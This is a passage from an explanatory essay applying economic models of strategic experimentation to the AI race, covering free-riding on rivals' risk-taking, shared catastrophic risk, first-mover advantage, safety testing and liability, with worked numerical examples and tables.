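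This makes the game much harder to solve, because the players' prospects after a breakdown now depend on how both rivals will behave at the new belief, which the analysis also has to work out. If one breakdown settled everything, they would simply stop and get nothing more from the technology. Keller and Rady can no longer give a formula for the planner's cutoff, but they show that it is higher than it would be if everyone quit at the first accident. There is still one symmetric equilibrium, with full effort at optimistic beliefs, partial effort in a middle range and none at pessimistic ones, and the players still take some risk at beliefs where a lone actor would hold back. If safe technologies fail rarely enough, players also still refuse weak free evidence.

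The model assumes that the size of an accident carries no information, so minor and major accidents change beliefs equally. AI developers would probably treat them differently.

### How good news differs

In the good-news game of Keller and colleagues, players free-ride at the end, when they have waited so long for a success that each is inclined to leave the remaining trials to the other. In the symmetric equilibrium, their effort fades so quickly that they never quite reach the belief at which a lone player would give up. When players learn from breakdowns instead of successes, free-riding is worst at the start. Once someone begins experimenting, the players gradually stop waiting for each other unless a breakdown occurs.

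Other results also change when good news is conclusive. Turn-taking then always beats the symmetric equilibrium on average, weak free information does no harm, and no player experiments beyond the point where a lone actor would stop. The encouragement effect returns in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, where a success is promising but not conclusive. A player that has a success can bring discouraged rivals back to experimenting and still learn from what they find. A year without a breakdown has the same effect in the breakdowns model, because it is mildly good news that leaves plenty to learn.

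### Could rivals agree to share the risk?

All the equilibria so far use Markov strategies. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2021) remove this restriction in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* and find that much of the free-riding disappears.

Players can all take the risk while threatening to stop if any one of them holds back. A would-be free-rider then has nobody to learn from. If it would not experiment alone, its choice decides whether everyone experiments or no one does. It therefore weighs the downside of its own risk-taking against the information from everyone's, as the planner does.

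The threat works only if the others would carry it out, and after a large piece of good news they might be too optimistic to stop. Hörner and colleagues show that rivals can get as close as they like to the planner's solution when evidence includes a continuous noisy stream, because the belief then moves in small steps. When news comes only as occasional successes, they can get this close only if a single success is not too convincing. If a single success is conclusive, the threat does not extend risk-taking beyond the lone actor's cutoff.

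Their framework rules out sudden bad news, so it does not cover the breakdowns model. They conjecture that full cooperation is possible there too, and the running example shows why. Suppose both players put the danger at 70%, where cooperating is worth 0.4 to each. If one holds back, the other stops, and neither will restart alone because 70% is above the lone actor's cutoff of 60%. A brief period without a breakdown would not lower the belief enough to change this, and a breakdown would raise it. A player that holds back therefore gains almost nothing and loses the 0.4. The survey by Hörner and Skrzypacz reports efficiency in the bad-news case as a result, but the later paper offers it only as a conjecture, so it is safer to treat it as likely than as proven.

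In these games, players cooperate by taking more risk, and they punish a player who holds back by pausing too. People who worry about an AI race usually want an agreement to take less risk, and few of them would expect a laboratory to be upset when its competitor stopped. Pausing works as a punishment in these games because players want only information from each other.

### Whose accident is it?

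Every cutoff above depends on the assumption that a breakdown causes a loss of 30 for the player responsible and no loss for the other player. This roughly fits the Dreamliner fires, from which Airbus could learn with little harm to itself. It would also fit an AI accident that harmed only the company responsible, such as a faulty product that had to be withdrawn.

This model would not fit a catastrophe that spread beyond the company responsible. Waiting is attractive because the player that waits is safe while it watches, and the planner accepts a 71% chance of danger because one of the two players will come through the first disaster unharmed. If a disaster would hit both, a player that waited could still lose the 30 because of its rival's decision.

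## What changes when the disaster would hit both players?

Suppose now that a disaster costs both players 30, whichever of them causes it. The rest of the running example stays the same.

If the technology is dangerous and only one player takes the risk, that player's position is worth −13.3, just as it was for the lone actor. But the player that waits now also expects to lose 3 a year and earns nothing, so its position is worth −3/0.15 = −20. If both take the risk, each expects to lose 6 a year and earn 1, and the chance that a disaster ends the game doubles to 20% a year. Each position is then worth −5/0.25, which is also −20.

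A player whose rival goes ahead therefore loses 20 in the dangerous case whether or not it joins. In the safe case, it gains 20 by joining. So it should join unless it is certain of the danger.

| Belief in danger | Both take the risk | Only this player does | Only the rival does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 | 6.7 | −8 | 0 |
| 55% | −2 | 1.7 | −11 | 0 |
| 70% | −8 | −3.3 | −14 | 0 |

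At a belief of 55%, each player loses 2 if both go ahead, so both would prefer that neither did. But a player that expects its rival to hold back gains 1.7 by going ahead, and a player that expects its rival to go ahead cuts its loss from 11 to 2 by going ahead too. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by taking the risk whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had taken it. It arises at beliefs between 50% and 60%.

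Above 60%, neither player wants to go ahead alone, so restraint can hold without any agreement. At 70%, if each player expects the other to hold back, both will hold back and lose nothing. If each expects the other to go ahead, both will go ahead and lose 8, because a player that held back alone would lose 14. Both outcomes are self-enforcing, so the payoffs alone do not determine which one occurs.

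When each player suffers only from its own disasters, a cooperating pair would take the risk up to a belief of 71%, while rivals are certain to take it full-time only up to 45%. When a disaster harms both players, the pair should stop at 50%, but rivals may continue at any belief.

### Why waiting protects a player so little

A player that waits still learns from its rival, but if the technology is dangerous, the rival will eventually cause a disaster anyway. Joining in shortens the expected time until the disaster from ten years to five, which raises the present value of the loss from 20 to 24. The income the player earns before the disaster is worth 4, which exactly offsets this increase.

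The balance is exact only because of the numbers chosen. With a larger loss, the harm from bringing the disaster forward outweighs the extra income, and a player would rather wait until some quiet years have made the danger look less likely. The table shows how the cutoffs change.

| Loss to each player | Cooperating pair | Lone actor | Player whose rival is already taking the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
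| 30 | 50% | 60% | 100% |
| 60 | 31% | 38% | 63% |
| 300 | 8% | 9% | 16% |
| 3,000 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

The last column is always twice the first, apart from rounding. For income b, loss D and discount rate r, the pair should stop at

p = b(r + 2λ) / (2λ(rD + b))

and a player with an active rival stops at double that belief, because it keeps all the income from its own risk-taking but bears only half the harm. A bigger disaster makes everyone more careful, but it doesn't close this gap.

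### Can the size of the disaster stop mattering?

Some models of the AI race reach a much bleaker result, in which even an enormous shared loss deters nobody. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the first player to deploy wins a prize V at a cost I. Let p be the chance that deployment ends in a catastrophe costing each player D. If the winner takes everything, the two positions are worth

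leader: (1 − p)V − pD − I

follower: −pD

The loss pD appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. The player prefers to lead whenever (1 − p)V exceeds I, even if leading has a negative value overall.

This depends on two assumptions. The first is that the follower faces the same risk whatever it does, whereas in the running example a second active player makes disaster come sooner. The second is that someone will deploy, so the comparison leaves out the case where both hold back, which would be worth zero to each and might be better than either option it compares. The paper defends the second assumption by describing a race already under way, in which a player takes its rival's acceleration for granted. If players do, a larger disaster won't restrain them. But at a belief of 70%, it's unclear whether they should, because restraint would also sustain itself if each player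 expected it of the other.

The same paper shows that a larger disaster can encourage pre-emption if each player thinks its own system is safer. A player that puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% for its own system and 30% for its rival's believes that deploying first would lower its risk of disaster by 20 percentage points. With a loss of 30, that adds 6 to the apparent benefit of going first. The rival may also believe its own system is safer, although at least one of them must be wrong.

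Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let both countries choose whether to accelerate, which makes restraint possible again. One accelerating country exposes both to the full loss from a catastrophe, so a country that expects its rival to accelerate always does the same. If the rival holds back, accelerating improves a country's chance of being first but exposes it to a loss it would not otherwise face. When the expected gain from that better chance exceeds the loss, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. When the loss is larger, which happens above 60% in the running example, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the strategies could change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one.

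Rivals may also be unequal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that both states pause if they see the cost of catastrophe as high enough, and both race if they fear being overtaken more than catastrophe. In some cases in between, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard still sees more to gain from closing the gap.

### A disaster shared between generations

The fullest analysis of learning under shared harm concerns generations instead of companies. *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk* (Pitsuwan, 2022) studies an endless line of generations that each live for two periods. The young generation decides whether to use a risky technology and keeps all the benefit. A catastrophe hurts everyone alive, including the old, who gain nothing from the technology. As in the running example, a catastrophe proves that the technology is dangerous, so all later generations avoid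 it.

Write b for the benefit, set the damage from a catastrophe at 1, and let λ be the chance that a dangerous technology causes one during a single generation's use. The discount factor δ is the weight a generation gives to its old age. Its payoff is

(b − pλ)a − δ(1 − pλa)p′λa′

where a is 1 if it uses the technology and 0 if not, a′ is the next generation's choice, and p′ is the belief that generation inherits after a quiet period. The first part is what the generation gains or loses while young. The second is the harm it can expect in old age from its successor.

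A generation that thought only about its youth would use the technology up to a belief of b/λ, where b is the benefit and λ is the catastrophe probability. Pitsuwan proves that a continuous range of cutoffs extends on both sides of this one, and that any cutoff in the range is an equilibrium if every generation follows it. The table uses b = 0.3 and λ = 0.5.

| Cutoff | Formula | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
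|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted generation | b/λ | 60% | 60% |
| Lowest equilibrium | the larger of b/(λ(1 + δ(1 − λ))) and b(1 − λ)/(λ(1 − b)) | 48% | 43% |
| Highest equilibrium | b/(λ(1 − δλ)), up to 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Best for all generations | b(δλ + 1 − δ)/(λ(δb + 2(1 − δ))) | 39% | 70% |

### Why some generations hold back and others rush

Cautious equilibria are those with cutoffs below 60%. Suppose δ is 0.5, every generation uses a cutoff of 50%, and the current belief is 55%. Using the technology would bring the young generation a benefit of 0.3 against expected damage of 0.275, a net gain of 0.025. But if nothing went wrong, the belief would fall to 38% and the next generation would use the technology too. This possibility adds about 0.07 to the young generation's expected harm in old age, leaving a net loss of about 0.04, so it holds back.

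This caution has a limit. If the cutoff were very low, a generation could use the technology for a period and its successor would still be too worried to use it. The earlier generation would then have no reason to hold back, which is why the formula for the lowest equilibrium has a second part.

Pre-emptive equilibria have cutoffs above 60%. With a cutoff of 75% and a belief of 70%, the next generation will use the technology whatever this one does, so a generation that holds back expects to lose 0.175 in old age. If it goes ahead, it expects to lose about 0.14 in total, with 0.05 lost while young and about 0.09 when old. Going ahead is better because the generation collects the benefit and because a catastrophe now would stop its successor from causing one later. As in the running example, the disaster a player causes partly replaces one that somebody else would have caused.

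Both kinds of behaviour come from the shared harm. When Pitsuwan removes it, so that a catastrophe hurts only the generation responsible, every generation uses the short-sighted cutoff. The same happens if everyone knows which generation will be last. That generation has no successor to worry about, so it uses the short-sighted cutoff, and Pitsuwan shows by working backwards that all the earlier ones do too.

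### Too much risk and too little

A planner who cared about all generations would correct two mistakes the young make. They ignore the harm they do to the old, which leads them to take too much risk. They also ignore what their experience would teach people born later, which leads them to take too little.

At a discount factor of 0.5, the first mistake dominates. Every equilibrium cutoff is above the planner's 39%, so generations may use the technology when they should leave it alone. At 0.9, the planner values the knowledge more and would raise the cutoff to 70%, which is within the equilibrium range. Generations could settle on the planner's cutoff even though each cares only about itself. They could also settle on 50% and miss a technology worth trying, or on 90% and try one they should avoid. In this example, an equilibrium can match the planner's cutoff only if the discount factor is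 at least about 0.65.

In some cases, every equilibrium also involves too little risk. If the benefit falls to 0.2 and the discount factor rises to 0.98, the planner would go up to 86%, but the players don't go beyond 78% in any equilibrium.

Pitsuwan finds that giving the old an equal vote overcorrects for the harm they suffer. With the original benefit of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.5, it lowers the equilibrium cutoffs to between 27% and 34%, below the planner's 39%. Voters now count the harm to everyone alive, but still don't count the benefit of the knowledge to later generations. Giving the young about 65% of the power would make the planner's cutoff an equilibrium again.

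### When the damage cannot be undone

In the version of Pitsuwan's model described so far, a catastrophe does damage for only one period. In an extension, the catastrophe never ends, so a generation that causes one in its youth still suffers from it in old age.

| Cutoff when damage is permanent | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest equilibrium | 34% | 26% |
| Highest equilibrium | 48% | 41% |
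| Best for all generations | 21% | 15% |

All the cutoffs fall, and the planner's falls by the largest proportion because the damage reaches everyone yet to be born. In this example, every equilibrium now involves too much risk at both discount factors. Pitsuwan concludes that pre-emption disappears, since no equilibrium cutoff is above the short-sighted cutoff of 60%. He reasons that a generation can no longer get its catastrophe over with before its successor acts.

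That conclusion depends on the benchmark. The 60% figure includes only the damage a generation suffers while young. If the damage its own catastrophe would do to it in old age is also included, a generation with a discount factor of 0.5 and no successor to worry about would stop at 40%. In some equilibria, generations go ahead at beliefs up to 48%. At a belief of 45%, a generation in such an equilibrium goes ahead only because it expects its successor to do so, which is pre-emption in the ordinary sense. Permanent damage therefore weakens pre-emption considerably but does not eliminate it.

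### From generations to rivals

Unlike generations, which take turns, companies can act at the same time and respond to each other within months. We can use the running example to test whether Pitsuwan's results still hold despite this difference.

Suppose two rivals both use a cutoff of 50%, so each goes ahead only if it puts the danger at or below that level. Both currently put it at 55%. In the first table's prisoner's dilemma, a player got 1.7 for going ahead alone, but only if its rival never followed. A rival that is watching would follow after two years without a disaster, because its belief would have fallen to 50%. Going first is then worth about −1, so the player holds back for the same reason as a cautious generation. Pre-emption is also still an equilibrium, because a player that expects its rival to go ahead at any belief will do so too. So is any other shared cutoff from 50%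 to 100%.

This caution depends on the rival responding quickly. If the rival could not see the trial or needed many years to restart its own programme, going first would again be tempting at 55%.

The finding of too little risk-taking carries over less well. The best cutoff for the pair is 50%, and none of these shared cutoffs is lower. If the cutoff were lower, a player could go first and bring its rival in, and both would gain. Companies can gain this way because they expect to be around to profit from what they learn, while Pitsuwan's generations die before most of the benefit arrives. A government that expects to lose office in a few years may be more like one of his generations.

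Even the 50% cutoff is best only for the two players. If outsiders also lost 270 in a disaster, a planner who counted that loss would stop at about 14%.

Research on shared natural resources also suggests that players take too much risk. *Threatening thresholds?* (Diekert, 2017) studies several users of a resource, such as a freshwater reservoir, that collapses if their total use passes a certain level. Each user keeps the gain from taking more, while everyone bears the risk of collapse. Everyone also benefits from learning that a higher level of use is safe, which partly offsets the excess, but Diekert finds that experimentation is still too aggressive in most cases. When the users know what level triggers collapse, conserving the resource and emptying it at once can both be equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh also find that racing and restraint can coexist at intermediate levels of risk, although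 the firms in their model have nothing to learn.

Diekert's users become less willing to experiment as the amount they know they can safely take becomes more valuable. The running example leaves this out by setting the payoff from holding back at zero. An AI company that could make good profits from its existing systems would have more to lose from a shared disaster, so it would have more reason to hold back.

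Companies also deal with each other repeatedly and remember what their rivals did. A generation in Pitsuwan's model chooses only once, so nobody can reward or punish it later for that choice. Long-lived rivals could agree to hold back and threaten to race if either broke the agreement. With shared harm, carrying out that threat would endanger both of them. At a belief of 55%, the threat would be credible, because racing is the best response to a rival that races. Each player would lose 2 if both raced.

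## What changes when the first to deploy gains an advantage?

In the running example, a player that holds back loses income only while it waits. An AI firm might lose more, because a rival that releases first can win customers and data that are hard to take back. Choi and colleagues include this advantage in a model with two firms and two periods.

A safe product earns a sole seller 1 per period. A dangerous one causes a disaster in its first period on the market, and the seller loses L and withdraws it. Each firm can release its product in the first period, or spend that period testing it and then decide whether to release it. The test never flags a safe product as dangerous, and it detects a dangerous one with probability q. Everyone sees whether a released product was safe, but test results stay private.

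Two firms that release at the same time split the market, and any losses, equally. If one releases early and the other late, the early firm keeps a share k of the market, where k is more than half. Choi and colleagues give several reasons for this advantage. Users' corrections and habits improve the product, customers find it hard to switch, and a firm with better models can use them to build the next ones faster.

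### When can testing replace a trial?

Start with a firm that has no rival. If it puts the probability of danger at p and gives both periods equal weight, its two options are worth

release now: 2(1 − p) − pL

test first: (1 − p) − p(1 − q)L

A firm that tests gives up one period of profit for a chance of avoiding the disaster. The table shows what the firm does if a disaster would cost it 3.

| Share of dangerous products the test catches | Releases at once | Tests first | Never releases |
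|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | p below 40% | Never | p above 40% |
| 80% | p below 29% | 29% to 63% | p above 63% |
| 95% | p below 26% | 26% to 87% | p above 87% |
| 100% | p below 25% | p above 25% | Never |

A test that misses more than half of dangerous products has no effect on the firm's decision. With such a test, whenever a clean result would justify releasing later, releasing now is worth more, because release reveals whether the product is dangerous and earns money if it is safe. Better tests make the firm more cautious when p is fairly low, but when p is high they make it bolder, because it can now find out whether a product that looked too dangerous to try is safe.

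### What does a rival do to this choice?

The next example has two firms, whose products are either both safe or both dangerous. The loss is still 3, and p is 30%. Releasing early loses money on average in the first period, since 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so a firm would do it only to learn something or to get ahead. Choi and colleagues' formulas give each firm the following payoffs.

| First-period choices | Early firm keeps 60% | Early firm keeps 90% |
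|---|---|---|
| Both release early | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Only this firm does | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Only the rival does | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Both test, and the tests are perfect | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Both test, and the tests catch half of dangers | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A firm that deploys first and alone, for instance, takes the full first-period loss of 0.2. There is a 70% chance that the product is safe, in which case the firm keeps 60% of the market, so its expected payoff is −0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.22. The rival that watched takes no risk and gets the other 40% if the product is safe, so its expected payoff is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28.

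Suppose first that the tests are perfect. With a share of 60%, each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait and earn 0.35. With a share of 90%, each does better by releasing early, whatever the other does, so both release early and earn 0.25. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, because the firms would earn more in total if both waited. For shares between about 64% and 79%, either outcome can be an equilibrium. A firm will wait if it expects its rival to wait, but will release early if it expects its rival to do so, for fear of losing the larger share.

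If the tests catch only half of dangers and the share is 60%, one firm releases early and earns 0.22, while the other watches and earns 0.28. The watcher free-rides, but the two still earn 0.50 between them, the same as if both released, because a second trial of the same risk adds no information. The model doesn't determine which firm goes first.

If the first firm to deploy gets a 60% share, free-riding lowers the firms' combined profit when tests catch between about 84% and 88% of dangers. At 86%, for example, each firm earns 0.233 when both wait. Going first would earn a firm only 0.22, so both wait, even though a single early release would raise their combined profit from 0.47 to 0.50.

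When the first firm to deploy gets a 90% share, both firms release early however good the tests are. Until tests catch about 88% of dangers, the firms would also choose this if they decided together. Beyond that point they would both be better off waiting, but competition still leads them to release early, and they lose more by doing so as the tests improve.

Weak tests are a problem partly because the firms keep the results to themselves. If each test independently misses a dangerous product half the time, the product passes at least one of the two firms' tests 75% of the time. If the firms pooled their results, they would miss the danger only when both tests did, which happens 25% of the time. Waiting would then be worth 0.24 to each firm instead of 0.01, more than the 0.22 from going first, so with a share of 60% neither would release early. The chance of a disaster would fall from 30%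 to 7.5%. Choi and colleagues don't study this arrangement, but their payoffs suggest that shared test results could replace a risky trial even when each firm's own test is poor.

### Why similar products both reward haste and reward waiting

Many AI products build on a few similar models, so a flaw in one may well be present in another. Choi and colleagues represent this with a correlation ρ between the two firms' risks, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical.

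Correlation raises the reward for moving first because an early lead matters only if the rival's product is safe too. Otherwise the rival drops out and leaves the whole market anyway. With perfect tests, the gain from going first is

(1 − p) · (1 − p + ρp) · (k − ½)

The middle term is the chance that the rival's product is safe given that one's own is. With p at 30% and a share of 90%, the gain from going first is 0.196 if the risks are independent and 0.28 if they are identical. The loss from going first is 0.2, so each firm is just willing to wait if the other does when the risks are independent, but not when they are identical.

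Correlation also makes a rival's trial more informative. The next table again starts from 30% and shows what a firm believes about its own product after a test that catches half of dangers finds none.

| Correlation between the risks | The rival's product proved safe | The rival's product proved dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 48% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |

The firm releases in the second period if it believes the risk is below 25%. If the two firms' risks are independent, it releases even after seeing its rival fail. With a correlation of 0.5, it doesn't release after seeing that failure, so the rival's trial is worth waiting for.

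Which of the two effects matters more depends on how well a firm can test its own product. A firm with good tests has little to learn from its rival, so correlation mainly pushes it to release early, while a firm with poor tests has more reason to watch its rival.

### From too much haste to too little

Choi and colleagues also work out how the outcome changes as danger becomes more likely, assuming that the loss from a disaster equals one period's profit and that the two periods are weighted equally. Below a 50% chance of danger, releasing is worthwhile even in the first period, so the firms release whether or not they coordinate. Above 50%, there are three regimes.

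| Regime | Early firm keeps 60% | Early firm keeps 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | 50% to 55% | 50% to 64% |
| Too few early releases | 55% to 73% | 64% to 73% |
| No early release and no distortion | Above 73% | Above 73% |

In the first regime, the prize for moving first outweighs a fairly small expected loss. As danger becomes more likely, that loss grows and the prize shrinks, since a lead in a product that has to be withdrawn is worthless. Each firm then prefers that the other run the trial. When the probability of danger is above 73%, a trial isn't worth running even for the two firms together, so competition no longer changes anything.

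In Keller and Rady's model, rivals also free-ride only when they are fairly pessimistic. The optimistic ones behave as a planner would want because the model has no prize for being first, which would lead them to race.

Each regime is named for a distortion that occurs only at some combinations of test quality and correlation. The boundaries between regimes also depend on Choi and colleagues' assumption that when waiting and racing are both equilibria, the firms settle on the one that gives both a higher payoff. Without that assumption, a race driven by fear of missing out can also happen in the second regime, and even when the risks are independent.

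### Too few early releases for whom?

"Too few" here means fewer than would maximise the firms' own profits. L is only what a firm has to pay after a disaster, and the harm to everyone may be much larger.

In the example with identical risks and p at 30%, suppose that consumers gain as much from a safe product as its seller does, and that a disaster does harm of 30, of which the seller pays 3. An early release then has an expected value to society of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 30, or −6.2. If both firms wait and use tests that catch half of dangers, the value is about −5.4. With perfect tests, it is 1.4. Choi and colleagues find that when the harm is large and the two periods count about equally, society does best if neither firm releases early. In that case, free-riding may protect everyone else even though it costs the firms money.

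That comparison takes the second-period releases as given. With the weaker tests, society would be even better off if neither firm ever released, but a rule against early release would not achieve that.

Liability could stop firms from releasing on the strength of the weaker test. Choi and colleagues show that the right payment is the total harm divided by 1 plus the ratio of consumers' gains to profits. Here that is 15, which is enough to deter the release. It is only half of the harm because firms ignore consumers' gains as well as their losses. But liability doesn't remove the race between firms. To address the race, Choi and colleagues suggest policies that reduce the early firm's advantage or make AI systems less alike, such as public support for freely available models and for academic researchers' access to computing power. In the example with perfect tests, both firms could wait only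 if the early firm's share fell below 79%, and would be certain to wait only if it fell below 64%. Choi and colleagues accept that governments have few ways to bring about such changes and may have to regulate releases directly.

All this assumes that a firm that waits is unharmed by its rival's disaster. If a disaster reduced each firm's payoff by 3, whichever firm caused it, the waiting firm's payoff in the example would drop from 0.28 to −0.62, and it would prefer to deploy too, for a payoff of −0.2.

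### When states can wait to learn how to be safe

In Choi and colleagues' model, firms can find out whether a product is safe but cannot make it safer. The preliminary working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies rival states that learn to reduce the risk as they go.

Each state has one of three levels of technical knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level each period. It can hold back, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or (from the second level) deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. At the top level, a state can deploy without risk. Winning has a payoff of 0, and a disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. Losing reduces a state's payoff by an amount between 0 and 1, which Stafford and colleagues call enmity. Each state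 would therefore rather lose than share a disaster.

In one of their examples, one state is a level ahead and enmity is 0.3. Each state has a 25% chance per period of learning more, and the safer version causes a disaster 5% of the time. The last column follows from their parameters.

| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
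|---|---|---|
| 16% | Both always deploy the most powerful version | 17% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the safer version and the laggard waits, but both deploy the most powerful version if they draw level | 9% |
| 22% | Both wait, and deploy the safer version if they draw level | 4% |

The race is least likely to end in disaster when the powerful version of the technology is most dangerous, because the states then avoid it. A safety improvement that cut its risk from 22% to 16% would make a disaster about four times as likely. Even cutting the risk to 6% would leave the chance of disaster at about 6%, which is still higher than if the risk had stayed at 22%. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. These figures are for the least dangerous equilibrium, so real rivals might do worse.

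Whether a closer race is more dangerous depends on enmity. In the middle row, the laggard stays out of the race until it catches up, and the chance of disaster then rises from 9% to 19%. If enmity is high and the laggard is not too far behind, it will cut corners to avoid losing, and the danger falls once it draws level. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to take such risks to beat the United States to a new weapon, but that Russia might.

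Unlike in a bandit game, the states' knowledge grows with time whether or not anyone deploys, and neither learns anything from the other's narrow escapes. A state has no reason to wait for its rival to go first. If it waits, it does so to improve its own technology, and it risks the rival winning or causing a disaster in the meantime.

### How early would pre-empting rivals deploy?

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, too, research makes the technology safer over time. Suppose the chance of catastrophe after t years of research is e^(−0.1t), which falls by about 10% a year. The first to deploy pays a cost of 1 and wins the whole prize if there is no catastrophe. If there is one, each player loses 30. If the prize is worth 10, three different dates matter.

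| Test for deploying | Condition, with prize V, cost I, loss D and chance of catastrophe p | First met after | Chance of catastrophe then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading is better than following | (1 − p)V > I | 1 year | 90% |
| Leading is better than nothing | (1 − p)V > I + pD | 15 years | 22% |
| The two players together gain | (1 − p)V > I + 2pD | 21 years | 13% |

A player that is sure its rival will otherwise deploy is willing to go first after a single year, when a catastrophe is almost certain. The paper calls the gap between the first two conditions the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. Raising the loss from 30 to 300 enlarges this region, because its start stays at one year while its end moves from 15 years to about 35.

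This result depends on the assumption that someone will deploy. Without that assumption, players at the one-year mark would much rather continue research than deploy and almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

The paper also argues that a warning event, such as a serious but survivable accident, would not slow the race, because it would make players expect a larger loss and the size of the loss cancels out of the first condition. An accident could also raise p, the chance of catastrophe, which does not cancel. But in this example, players would stop only if the accident left them more than 90% sure of catastrophe. The pessimistic conclusion therefore still holds here, mainly because the prize is much larger than the cost of competing for it.

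The paper proposes closing the region with a deposit that the first player forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate, whether or not harm follows. A deposit avoids the problem that nobody can collect damages after a terminal catastrophe. The paper puts the required amount at twice the loss, or 60 here, but its equation applies the penalty only if a catastrophe happens. A penalty for every uncertified deployment could be smaller. After ten years of research, when the chance of catastrophe is 37%, a penalty of 22 would have the same effect.

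The alternative is to share the prize. At the same ten-year point, the follower would need about 48% of it. In Choi and colleagues' model, perfectly tested firms wait once the follower can expect a little over a third of the market, partly because the follower doesn't suffer from the leader's disaster.

In the static game of Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, firms race at an expected loss even without time pressure. As Fudenberg and Koh describe it, each firm chooses once how much safety to give up for a better chance of finishing first. Because they decide only once, firms cannot stop after an accident or respond to a rival that holds back, so the model cannot show whether learning would help.

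### What if everyone knows the risk?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms make decisions continuously and can respond to each other, but they have nothing to learn. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, so a firm benefits for as long as it is ahead rather than winning a single prize. A disaster ends both firms' profits, and it can happen only while the more capable firm's capability exceeds the safety threshold.

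Suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's profits by 20% a year, that a rival doing so lowers them by 10%, and that safety advances at half that speed. If the hazard is the same however far the leader is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on the size of that hazard.

| Yearly hazard when ahead of safety | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing |
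| Above 10% | Pacing only |

When firms pace, a leader close enough to the safety threshold slows to the speed at which safety advances and lets its rival catch up. The two then advance together no faster than safety does. Profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race and 5% when both pace, so both prefer racing if the hazard is below 5% a year. The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival always races. If this leader slows to the speed of safety, it gives up 10% a year of growth from its own development, which is worthwhile only if the hazard it avoids is above 10% a year.

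In general, if a firm's own development raises its profits at rate a, its rival's development lowers them at rate b, and safety research moves at a fraction g of full speed, the two cutoffs are (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a. Faster safety research lowers both. If it moved at three-quarters of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 2.5% and 5%, and firms facing a hazard of 6% would no longer race in equilibrium.

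Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model are more cautious when the risk is larger, whereas in the suicide-region paper a larger risk doesn't change what players do. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model can reduce the danger by slowing down, because only the more capable firm's position matters, and it keeps earning after it does. A player in the suicide-region paper who holds back neither reduces the danger nor keeps earning, since its rival will deploy anyway and take everything.

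Those results assume Markov strategies, but Fudenberg and Koh also let firms respond to the full history of play. In the middle range, firms can then sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either stops pacing, although a delay before rivals can see new capabilities makes this harder. At low hazards, Fudenberg and Koh prove that firms that both start at the safety threshold will race even when they can respond to the full history, provided they discount the future heavily enough. With the numbers above, the proof requires the discount rate and the hazard to add up to more than 50% a year, so it covers only very impatient firms.

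Because the hazard is known, a firm willing to pace today would be just as willing after twenty years without a catastrophe. That would change if firms had to learn what the hazard is. Suppose the hazard ahead of the safety threshold is either 15% a year or zero, and both firms believe there is a 60% chance that it is 15%. The expected hazard is then 9% a year, which is in the range where they could either race or pace. If they race for about seven years without a catastrophe, that 60% falls to 33% and the expected hazard to 5%, where racing is the only equilibrium. If they pace, they run no risk but get no evidence, so their belief stays at 60% and pacing remains possible.

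This calculation only puts an average hazard into cutoffs meant for a known hazard. Firms that expected to learn about the hazard would also consider the value of that knowledge, which would move the cutoffs. Still, the calculation suggests that the choice between racing and pacing may be harder to reverse than Fudenberg and Koh's model implies.

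## What if players cannot see what their rivals have tried?

In the game where players wait and learn from a rival's risk-taking, each player knows how much risk the other has taken and whether anything went wrong. An AI company often doesn't know how much risk a competitor has taken. It would almost certainly notice a catastrophe, but the competitor might use a dangerous system internally for months before outsiders knew it existed.

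If no catastrophe has occurred, the technology may be safe, or the rival might not have taken the risk yet. Suppose two players both start with a 50% belief that the technology is dangerous, with λ at 0.1. One has used it for five years and the other for one, both without a catastrophe. If each counts only its own years, their beliefs fall to 38% and 48%. If they shared their records, they would count six player-years and agree on 35%.

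A careful player would allow for the possibility that its rival has used the technology unseen. Suppose a player that has taken no risk thinks its rival is equally likely to have been active for the past five years or idle throughout. Five years without a disaster lower its belief in danger from 50% to 45%, whereas they would lower it to 38% if it knew the rival had been active. The probability it assigns to the rival having been active also falls from 50% to 45%, because an active rival might have had a disaster by now.

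### Why no fixed starting date works

*Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2016) studies a version of the breakdowns game in which players see each other's breakdowns but not each other's activity. Tax evasion is one of its examples, since people evade in private but are usually caught publicly. As in Keller and Rady's version, each player suffers only from its own breakdowns.

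In the running example, two rivals that put the danger below 45% both take the risk at once, as they do when activity is visible. If they put it above 60%, the lone actor's cutoff, neither ever starts. The difficulty arises when they put the danger between 45% and 60%.

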